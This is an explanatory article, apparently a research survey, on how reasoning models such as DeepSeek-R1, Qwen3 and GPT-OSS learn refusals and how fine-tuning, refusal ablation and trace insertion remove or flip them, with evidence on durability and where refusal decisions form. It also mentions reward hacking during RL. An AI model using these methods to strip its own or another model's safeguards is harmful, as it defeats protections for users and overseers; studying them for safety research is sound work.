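# Changing the refusals and values of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

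## How reasoning models acquire refusals and values, and how others change them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. The best-known open example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Others include Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Like ordinary chat models, they decline some requests, avoid some subjects and keep to certain standards, such as telling the truth. Developers train this behavior in, and other people can train or edit it out. Large-scale reinforcement learning shaped these models, or the larger models whose outputs they imitate. It is an open question whether that makes their behavior harder to overwrite than an ordinary chat model's, and how overwriting it affects the written reasoning.

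Others can change these models because their weights are open. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine which piece of text it produces next. A developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it privately and publish a modified version, or derivative, and cannot later undo the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections.

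A model's size limits who can change it. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer, while the smaller GPT-OSS model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. This is one reason so much hobbyist work is on small models, which were often trained differently from the famous ones.

### How the training works

Every model discussed here starts as a base model, which has been trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text and has few fixed ways of responding. Developers then train it further using some mix of two methods.

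In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with fixed example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. If the examples include polite refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to imitate those refusals.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts at each question and compared each score with the rest of the group:

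advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If a correct answer to a math problem scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training pushes the model toward the correct attempts and, less strongly, away from the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts score the same, the comparison provides no training signal. Training also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek-AI replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

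Developers who want RL to shape refusals usually need a reward model, a second network trained to score responses, because a simple program can check a math answer but not whether a refusal was right. The model in training can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for math and code.

Distillation takes less compute than RL. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", often by plain SFT on text the teacher wrote. The student can pick up both the teacher's reasoning style and its way of responding to users without any RL of its own.

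The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is ordinary text that the model generates between special markers before its answer. It matters to refusals because, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains, a chat model without a trace has to refuse or comply in the first words of its response, whereas a reasoning model could settle the matter anywhere in a long trace.

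### Three kinds of trained-in behavior

It is better to distinguish three kinds of behavior that developers train into a model, though people who publish "uncensored" models often treat them as one.

- **Safety refusal** is declining a request because the model judges it harmful. A user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbor's door, and the model declines.
- **Topic censorship** is declining or slanting answers on politically restricted subjects. A user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the model changes the subject or gives the official line.
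- **Broader values** cover conduct in general, honesty among them. A user asks for confirmation that 17 times 6 is 112, and an honest model answers that it is 102.

A modification can remove one of these and leave the others in place, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. The model may also have acquired them in different ways. DeepSeek-AI groups its safety tests into discrimination, illegal behavior, harmful behavior and ethical issues. It says only that the labels in its safety training data follow "predefined safety guidelines", so it is unclear whether those guidelines covered political subjects. The instructions for the separate filter on DeepSeek's own service do require answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations.

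### Where each model family got its refusals

**DeepSeek-R1.** DeepSeek-AI first built R1-Zero, an experimental model, by applying RL directly to a base model. Its rewards covered only correct answers and proper formatting, not harm. R1 went through four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, RL on reasoning problems, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of RL that added general requests. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the stages came in this order because preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning reliable.

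In that final round, DeepSeek-AI added a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored the entire response, including the reasoning trace, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer. The round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek-AI used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. RL therefore trained R1's refusals only briefly and late in the process. Some refusals may also have come from imitation in the preceding SFT stage, which reused portions of the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.

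The finished model refuses relatively few requests. On 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, R1 alone rejected 5.6% and gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, while DeepSeek-V3 rejected 8.1% and gave unsafe answers to 17.6%. DeepSeek's official service adds an external filter, which matches queries against a keyword list and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. With the filter on, R1's rejections rose to 27.3% and its unsafe answers fell to 8.5%. About four in five of the service's refusals on these questions therefore came from the filter. The downloadable weights don't include it, so an unmodified copy of R1 run at home can be more permissive than the website.

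**The distilled versions of R1.** Alongside R1, DeepSeek-AI released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen models and Meta's open-weight Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, using SFT without RL. Five started from base models. The largest started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, so it may have kept refusals that Meta had trained in.

About 600,000 of the samples used to train the distilled models are reasoning samples from the checkpoint at the end of the *first* RL stage, and the other 200,000 or so came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data and related sources, although DeepSeek-AI describes the samples as R1's. The distilled models therefore learned from text that predates R1's safety reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is documented for them. Any refusals they have were learned from the earlier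 checkpoint or DeepSeek-V3, or remain from the models they were fine-tuned from.

**QwQ-32B.** Willison (2025) dates the first QwQ model to November 2024; QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. According to Alibaba (2025), it builds on the company's Qwen2.5-32B and can run on consumer-grade hardware. The Qwen Team's post says training began from a "cold-start checkpoint", a model with some preparatory training. The team then ran RL on math and code, using one program to check the answers and another to run the code. Finally, it added a shorter RL stage for general abilities, with a general reward model and some rule-based checks. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card lists both SFT and RL among the training stages.

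None of these accounts mentions safety. The post reports that the general stage improved instruction following, alignment with human preferences and performance as an agent. A reward model built on human preferences may well reward some refusals, but that is a guess. QwQ-32B had its own RL training, but the source of its refusals is undocumented.

**Qwen3** models have one of two training histories. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the flagship models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B: SFT on long reasoning traces, RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, more SFT to teach the model to answer with or without a trace, and general RL on more than 20 kinds of task. The report groups the aims of the general stage under five headings, from following instructions to using tools. None of the headings is safety, but one is alignment with human preferences, so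 the uncertainty about QwQ applies here too.

The smaller models, including the popular Qwen3-8B, went through none of this. The Qwen team trained them by distillation instead, using about a tenth of the compute. The student models first imitated text from teacher models. Then they wrote their own responses, and training moved their word-by-word probabilities toward those a teacher assigned to the same text. This second phase resembles RL in that the student learns from its own output, but there is no reward, and the target is still the teacher's behavior. Qwen3-8B is therefore somewhere between a plain SFT model and an RL model, which matters for any theory that attributes durability to a model learning from its own attempts.

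OpenAI released the two **GPT-OSS** models in August 2025, after training them with RL similar to that used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models. It trained them explicitly on refusals through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its trace. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers make the training examples. Each prompt has a safety category, and each category has a written policy. A capable reasoning model receives the prompt and the relevant policy, then writes a trace and an answer that take the policy into account. The model in training learns from these examples by SFT. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a subsequent RL stage in which a judge model that takes safety into account supplies the reward. OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the pretraining text, especially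 hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. This differs from refusal training because prompting or training a model to stop refusing does not give it knowledge it never learned, though someone could still teach it the missing material.

| Model | RL on the model itself | Documented training on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | RL with a safety reward model, in the last 400 steps |
| R1's distilled versions | No | None |
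| QwQ-32B | Yes | None named |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B | Yes | None named |
| Qwen3-14B and smaller, Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | None named |
| GPT-OSS (both sizes) | Yes | SFT, then RL, on reasoning about written policies |

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been superseded. Qwen3 replaced QwQ, and DeepSeek moved step-by-step reasoning into its general-purpose line with DeepSeek-V3.1 in August 2025. The Qwen3-VL models, which also handle images, followed from September, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) again attributes the small versions to distillation from stronger models. The difference in training between a flagship and its smaller namesakes therefore continued after early 2025.

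### What a test of the question would need

Many of the "RL-trained" reasoning models that hobbyists modify never had any RL. An 8-billion-weight distillation of R1 learned its refusals by imitation, so even if they are easy to remove, R1's own refusals may not be. Research has the same problem. Of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, three are distillations and only GPT-OSS-20B had RL.

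Even a model trained with RL may not have learned its refusals that way. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B spent much of their RL on problems with checkable answers, and nobody outside the company that trained them knows how much of it affected refusals. A model could learn mathematics entirely through RL and refusals entirely from a few thousand SFT examples. RL might then make its mathematical behavior durable but have no bearing on its refusals. R1 and GPT-OSS are the only models for which published evidence shows that RL acted on refusals, and in both, SFT may have partly shaped the refusals beforehand.

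A controlled experiment would teach two copies of one base model the same refusals, one by SFT and the other by RL, and measure how much effort it takes to undo each. Comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of the training method, because those models also differ in size, data, base model and initial refusal rate.

### Two ways of changing a released model

The more familiar way to change a model's refusals and values is further supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the developer's training on examples of the desired behavior. The same technique can remove refusals or add them, depending on whether the examples show the model answering questions it used to decline or declining questions it used to answer. Researchers call it harmful fine-tuning when they train a model on bad behavior to test how well its alignment lasts. Anyone fine-tuning a reasoning model must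 also choose whether the examples include reasoning traces, and a model trained on bare answers can lose some of its habit of reasoning.

Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, needs no example answers for the model to imitate. Arditi and others studied chat models that don't write reasoning traces, and found a single direction in their internal activity that controls refusal. This direction is the difference between a model's average activity when it refuses and when it complies. Removing it, either from the activity while the model runs or permanently from the weights, largely disables refusal with little harm to other abilities. Whether this works as cleanly on models that reason before answering has to be tested.

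### How researchers score refusal

Claims about removing refusals usually rest on one number, the residual refusal, which is the share of harmful test requests that the modified model still refuses. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as a refusal.

A fast, repeatable way to detect refusals is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", but this can count an apology as a refusal and miss refusals that are worded unusually. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the response and classifies the result. DeepSeek-AI used a version of GPT-4o as the judge, with three labels. A response is "unsafe" if it breaks the standards, "safe" if it engages with the question and warns of the risks, and a "rejection" if it only declines. On a sample, its labels matched those of human assessors more than 95% of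 the time. These definitions help explain R1's low rejection rate, since a relevant answer with a suitable warning counts as safe, not as a rejection.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a judge that gives each response a score from 0 to 1. The score combines a yes-or-no verdict on refusal with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, so a vague, partial answer scores lower than detailed help. The judge's input includes the request and the final response but not the reasoning trace.

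Including the reasoning trace in the evaluation can change the result considerably. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 without its external filter on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and reported a safety score of 58% with the trace hidden and 35% with it visible. Many of the failures involved copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so not every failure was dangerous advice. But the 23-point gap comes from the same model on the same benchmark, and a study that scores only final answers will miss anything harmful in the trace.

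## Why training by reinforcement learning might make behavior harder to overwrite

Before anyone can test whether RL makes refusals durable, they have to decide what would count as durable. "Harder to overwrite" can mean at least four things. A researcher can measure each by modifying two models in the same way and comparing them:

- effort: how much further training it takes to bring the refusal rate down to a chosen level
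- residual refusal: how many harmful requests the model still refuses after a fixed amount of training or a fixed edit
- cost in ability: how much skill at other tasks, such as mathematics, the model loses for the same drop in refusals
- speed of return: how quickly the old behavior comes back when someone trains the model on it again

Resistance to an edit can be measured by how much of the behavior survives or by how much the edit damages the model's other abilities, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose the same edit leaves model A refusing 5% of harmful requests and unable to do long division, while model B still refuses 40% and does mathematics as well as before. B kept more of its refusals, but A is harder to modify without ruining its other abilities.

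In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models toward safe answers for varying lengths of time, then trained them the opposite way. The safe behavior disappeared quickly however long the first round had lasted, so extra safety training did not increase the effort needed to remove it. But when the models were trained on safe answers again, those with a longer first round relearned faster.

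### Arguments for greater resistance

In SFT, a model learns to continue text that someone else wrote, so it gets little training in how to continue when its own output drifts from those examples. In RL, it learns from text it produced itself, including false starts. If the model begins to plan a harmful answer and then turns back, it can earn a high score, which makes turning back more likely next time. Over thousands of prompts, with many attempts at each, this could teach the model to refuse in a wide range of situations, and someone removing that behavior would have to undo it in all of them.

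*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that RL makes behavior harder to overwrite. Once a model begins nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so RL rarely penalizes what it would do after one. RL covers the situations a model gets into during training, and other people may later put it in different ones. I think this problem is likely to be smaller where traces discuss a request at length before refusing, and where the reward covers the trace, as R1's safety reward did for 400 steps.

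The other argument concerns the trace itself, which gives a reasoning model repeated chances to turn to refusal. Suppose that someone has modified a model so that it has only a 5% chance of turning to refusal at any one point, and that its trace contains ten such points. If the chances are independent, and a refusal stands once the model has reached it, the probability of refusing is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

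To bring the overall rate down to 5%, the modifier would have to cut each chance to about 0.5%.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten chances to refuse are independent and that the model never abandons a refusal. If a model that misses a request once tends to miss it every time, the extra chances help much less, and in the extreme case it refuses only 5% of the time. If a model that has decided to refuse has a 20% chance of changing its mind at each later point, it ends up refusing about 19% of the time. There is experimental evidence that a trace can restore refusals, but distilled models write traces too, so this argument applies to reasoning in general rather than to RL. RL would add to the effect only if it made the model more likely to switch to refusing or less likely to switch back.

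### RL may leave less to undo

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to possible responses and is zero when they match.

An invented example shows why the methods differ. Given a harmful request, a base model complies 70% of the time, refuses in a plain style 25% of the time and refuses in a formal style 5% of the time. RL that rewards any refusal removes the compliance and keeps the model's own mix of styles, five plain refusals to each formal one. SFT on a developer's examples, all of them formal, pushes the model into a style it hardly ever used. Both versions now refuse every time, but their KL divergences from the base model are different:

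RL: ln(1 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 1.2

SFT: ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 3.0

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that this kind of RL ends at the fully successful solution closest to the starting model. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal skill on the new task, the RL versions kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT versions lost a good deal. How far a model moved from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models.

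The source of the training text seems to matter more than whether the model is trained by RL or SFT. Sampling the model's own attempts and imitating only the correct ones worked much like full RL, and so did SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model. SFT on well-chosen text can keep a model as close to its starting point as RL does.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* offers a possible reason for the extra forgetting under SFT. In this 2026 analysis of a very simple classifier, fitting the style of the examples shifted decisions the model had learned earlier, even though every example was correct. If language models behave similarly, fine-tuning in an unfamiliar style could disturb refusals even when none of the new examples contradict them.

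If RL leaves a model near where it started, restoring the old behavior takes a smaller change. But any conclusion about durability is an inference, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a model forgets while it learns something new, not how long the new behavior lasts afterward.

### What the sparse weight changes mean

A similar argument is based on how few weights RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, with 86% unchanged in R1-Zero. After SFT, only 6% to 15% had stayed the same. The paper's definition of RL is broad enough to include direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't need the model to write new attempts.

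Undoing RL can mean restoring many weights, even when it changed only a small share of them. The 14% that changed in R1-Zero is about 94 billion of its 671 billion weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every part of the models they examined. R1-Zero was trained without a safety reward, however, so its figure reflects training for reasoning rather than refusals.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a training step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. RL generally takes smaller steps than SFT, because large ones destabilize it, so many of its changes are lost to rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their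 training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a check suited to the 16-bit format and found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. They don't think rounding fully explains the pattern. Five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. The runs also tended to avoid the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, which SFT changed more.

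The closest thing to a test of how durable these changes are comes from model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of 7-billion-weight models and tested them on grade-school mathematics. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that scored above the original pair's average when the pair was trained by SFT, but below it when the pair was trained by RL. This is some evidence that RL's changes are easy to disturb, but merging is a different operation from fine-tuning, and they tested mathematics and code, not refusals.

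### Safety training may act mainly on the first few words

Language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of aligned chat models with those of their base models at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens and were much alike after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Forcing the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. A developer can therefore make a model refuse reliably by changing little more than the first few words of its responses, and someone else can remove the refusals by changing those same words. Harmful fine-tuning altered the early tokens most.

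*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives mathematically that SFT and DPO produce shallow alignment, because once a refusal has begun, the rest follows naturally and the later tokens contribute little to training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RL from human feedback has the same weakness. If so, choosing RL over SFT makes little difference to how deep the alignment is.

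But safety training can affect more than the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages suppressed unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total as ordinary DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

Reasoning models complicate this argument because their first tokens are part of the reasoning trace. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies. The effect of its safety training extended across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This supports the idea that reasoning can extend the effect of safety training past the opening words. However, overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe depending on the new decision, so the safety of the reply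 still depended a good deal on that one point.

A model may also still register harm in an answer that it no longer refuses to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that interrupting an answer with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn exposes a strong internal signal of harmfulness, which becomes clearer as the answer goes on. A modification that removed the refusals but not this signal would leave little residual refusal, but the refusals might return quickly.

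### The pull back toward pretrained behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data, so the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. In their theory, further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely related to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the looser spring further.

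In one set of experiments, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on smaller numbers of bad examples. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then leveled off as the models approached their pretrained behavior. Scores initially fell faster for larger models and for models with more pretraining data.

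That suggests trained behavior would be less durable in a model as large as R1, but Ji and colleagues tested only SFT, on models with up to 13 billion weights. It is also unclear how their theory should count the data in RL, because the model generates the attempts it is trained on. If a long RL run counts as a large dataset, the theory would predict that the resulting behavior is harder to overwrite.

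*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness scores after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the opposite of the trend Ji and colleagues found. Both results could be right, because Ji and colleagues trained directly against the good behavior, while the mathematics examples were unrelated to it.

### The theory of alignment dynamics

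Huang and colleagues try to explain the reversion step by step. They begin with an alignment score, S, the probability that the model gives an aligned response, which here means refusing a harmful request.

Each SFT update raises the probability of the example response and lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts. Huang and colleagues call the first effect the driving force and the second the rebound force. If a model mostly refuses, the rebound force mainly lowers the probability of refusals.

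For a response one token long, and assuming that training on one token doesn't affect the others, the theory reduces to this:

change in S ≈ step size × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = overlap of the examples with the model's refusals − their overlap with its compliant answers

rebound force = (1 − S) × narrowness of compliant answers − S × narrowness of refusals

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different wordings. It is 1 if the model always uses the same wording and 0.1 if it uses ten wordings equally often.

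Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways of complying. Someone fine-tunes it on examples that match those ten answers, which gives a driving force of −0.1. If the model has a single stock refusal, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89, and the total is −0.99. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the rebound force is −0.08 and the total is −0.18. The single stock refusal therefore starts to disappear about 5.5 times as fast as the ten varied ones.

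For longer responses, the full theory weights each position by how likely the model is to reach it. This gives early tokens more influence, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' findings. The theory also includes a term for how training on one text affects predictions about another.

The theory also explains faster relearning. Two models can refuse equally often but differ in which refusals they are more likely to give. Reverse training may return S to its original value without erasing the preferences among refusals that safety training created. When training on safe examples resumes, the examples overlap more with the model's preferences than they did the first time, so the driving force is stronger.

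Huang and colleagues varied how narrow the safety training was, from one fixed refusal sentence to safe answers in ten styles. The narrower it was, the faster safety declined during later training, even on ordinary instructions. To test relearning, they reversed the safety training until the model's behavior was back at its original level. One small model still assigned a higher probability to the old safe answers than it had before any safety training, and the difference grew with the length of that training.

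These results fit the theory but don't measure its forces, which are too complex to calculate for a full language model. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning is limited and that the way examples affect one another stays fairly stable throughout. Huang and colleagues leave RL to future work.

Even so, the theory's equation depends only on the model's current state. If someone uses SFT to reverse refusals that came from RL, the earlier training should matter only through what it left in the model. The refusals would be harder to reverse if RL had preserved many kinds of refusal than if it had settled on one stock phrase.

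### What each argument predicts

The table below gives predictions for the controlled experiment outlined earlier, in which one copy of a base model is trained with SFT and another with RL, and both are then fine-tuned to stop refusing. OpenAI has tested whether trained-in values persist, but this table covers refusals.

| Argument | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| RL trains on the model's own attempts | The RL copy takes more effort to change, especially on requests unlike the SFT examples |
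| A trace gives repeated chances to refuse | Both copies keep more refusals when they write traces, and longer traces help more |
| RL moves a model less | The RL copy takes less effort to change; SFT on text close to the model's own gives a similar result |
| RL changes few weights | The RL copy's refusals are easier to disturb, if the results from merging carry over |
| Safety training is shallow | Both copies lose their refusals quickly, unless training reached beyond the opening tokens |
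| Models revert to pretraining | Both copies fall quickly and then level off, with a faster initial fall in larger models |
| Alignment dynamics | Copies with equally varied refusals fall at similar rates; longer safety training speeds the return |

The copies would need to start with the same refusal rate, because a higher starting rate can make a model seem more resistant regardless of how it was trained. In Huang and colleagues' equation, S × (1 − S) is 0.09 for a model that refuses 90% of the time and about 0.01 for one that refuses 99% of the time. With similar forces, the second model would at first seem about nine times as resistant.

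## Experiments on where a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning trace gives a model repeated chances to refuse only if the outcome can still change while the model writes it. A model that has effectively settled on complying by the end of its first sentence has few chances left. Researchers have looked for the point at which the outcome stops changing by rerunning models from different places in their traces and by trying to predict the outcome from internal activity. They have also altered the activity or the trace to see the effect. Most of the models are small, and several are distillations.

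### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues asked whether refusal depends on which trace a model happens to write. Models choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different traces and different answers. The researchers used 1,946 requests from public benchmarks, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They added 500 more borderline requests for this comparison because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original ones. For each request, each of four models wrote five traces and then five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per model.

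Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request with the standard deviation among answers that share a trace. In their example, a request has two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation. If the traces made no difference and the model chose at random whether to refuse when it began its answer, both figures would be about 0.5.

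| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation by roughly half in the two R1 distillations, by 38% in Qwen3-8B, and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. In GPT-OSS-20B, then, the trace almost entirely determines the answer.

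Some of this reduction would appear even if traces had no effect, because small groups of answers tend to vary less than large ones. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 25 answers and complies in one by chance. The standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the five groups. Chance can't easily explain the much larger drop in GPT-OSS-20B. It also can't explain the requests where about half the answers comply but the answers from each trace all agree with one another. If each answer were a separate coin toss, that would happen about once in a million requests.

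The method can't locate the decision when a model refuses a request every time. Both standard deviations are then zero, whether the model decided before the trace or reached the same conclusion in all five traces. GPT-OSS-20B refused many of the requests every time.

### Restarting the trace after each sentence

To find which part of the trace determines the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which had studied how individual sentences influence reasoning about mathematics. They kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model write the rest, including the answer, ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. If the ten outcomes vary after three sentences but agree after four, the fourth sentence probably determined the outcome.

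They reported this for two models, using 32 requests each, chosen because the model's answers differed greatly between traces but hardly at all within one. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason. A student model that imitates finished traces could learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it, whereas RL rewards a model for reasoning that produces good answers. If so, RL would give the trace more influence over refusals. But the difference could also arise because GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the Llama model, or because OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about safety policies, partly by SFT.

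The requests also differed, because each model's set came from its own uncertain cases. The published examples for the Llama model are plainly harmful, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are more ambiguous. A model might take longer to decide whether to refuse an ambiguous request, regardless of how its developer trained it.

### The opening sentence in distilled models

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested the first sentence on its own. They took opening sentences from the Llama model's traces and had the model continue from each one 15 times. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one request, the average score was 0.00 after one opening and 0.98 after another. After other openings, the model refused in some continuations and complied in others.

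The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although the two models have different base models. Both learned from the same teacher's text, so they may have picked up the same associations between how a trace starts and how it ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They didn't try openings from the Qwen model on the Llama model, or any openings on R1 itself. Trying the openings on a model with a different teacher would also help, since they might have the same effect on any reasoning model.

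*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests caution about such transfers. It found that in decision-making tasks, inserting outside text had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations and the researcher selects one with the desired property. The Llama model wrote the openings, but they were outside text for the Qwen model, which makes differences between the two models' results hard to explain.

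In these distilled models, the opening-sentence effect resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found in chat models, except that the critical words are at the start of the reasoning trace, not the start of the answer. Changing whether the model refuses might require little more than changing how it begins to reason.

### Predicting the outcome before the trace

Other experiments found early signs of the outcome in GPT-OSS-20B too. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied it alongside three other open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity, to predict from the first token of the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal. It was 76% to 88% accurate, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A similar classifier that used only the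 token did little better than chance, so the useful information was in the model's internal activity.

They also cut traces short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. They scored disagreement among the answers as

4 × refusal rate × (1 − refusal rate)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.19.

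A reasoning trace can suggest more deliberation than takes place. Ri and colleagues found that 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

These results may be compatible with the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues averaged over large pools of requests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the few for which the trace changed the outcome. GPT-OSS-20B could decide almost immediately on most requests and more slowly on a minority of borderline ones. The probe may also partly detect how harmful a request seems, which would predict refusal well even if the trace could still change the outcome, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that the decision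 is final.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether the reasoning trace could change the decision to refuse by inserting short analyses into GPT-OSS-20B's trace. Analyses that treated harmless requests as harmful led to refusals in all seven cases. Analyses that excused harmful requests led to compliance in six of ten cases that the model had otherwise refused consistently, and in five of ten in a repeat of the test. The samples are tiny, and the model might never have written such text itself, but the outcome can't have been irreversible before the trace began.

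Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without a trace. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome either way. Where the outcome changed, the trace tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more, including on harmless requests, and the other three models comply more. The results for those three models weaken the argument that a trace adds protection by giving a model more chances to refuse. The content developers train a model to write in its trace may matter more than whether it writes one.

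### A drop at the end of the trace

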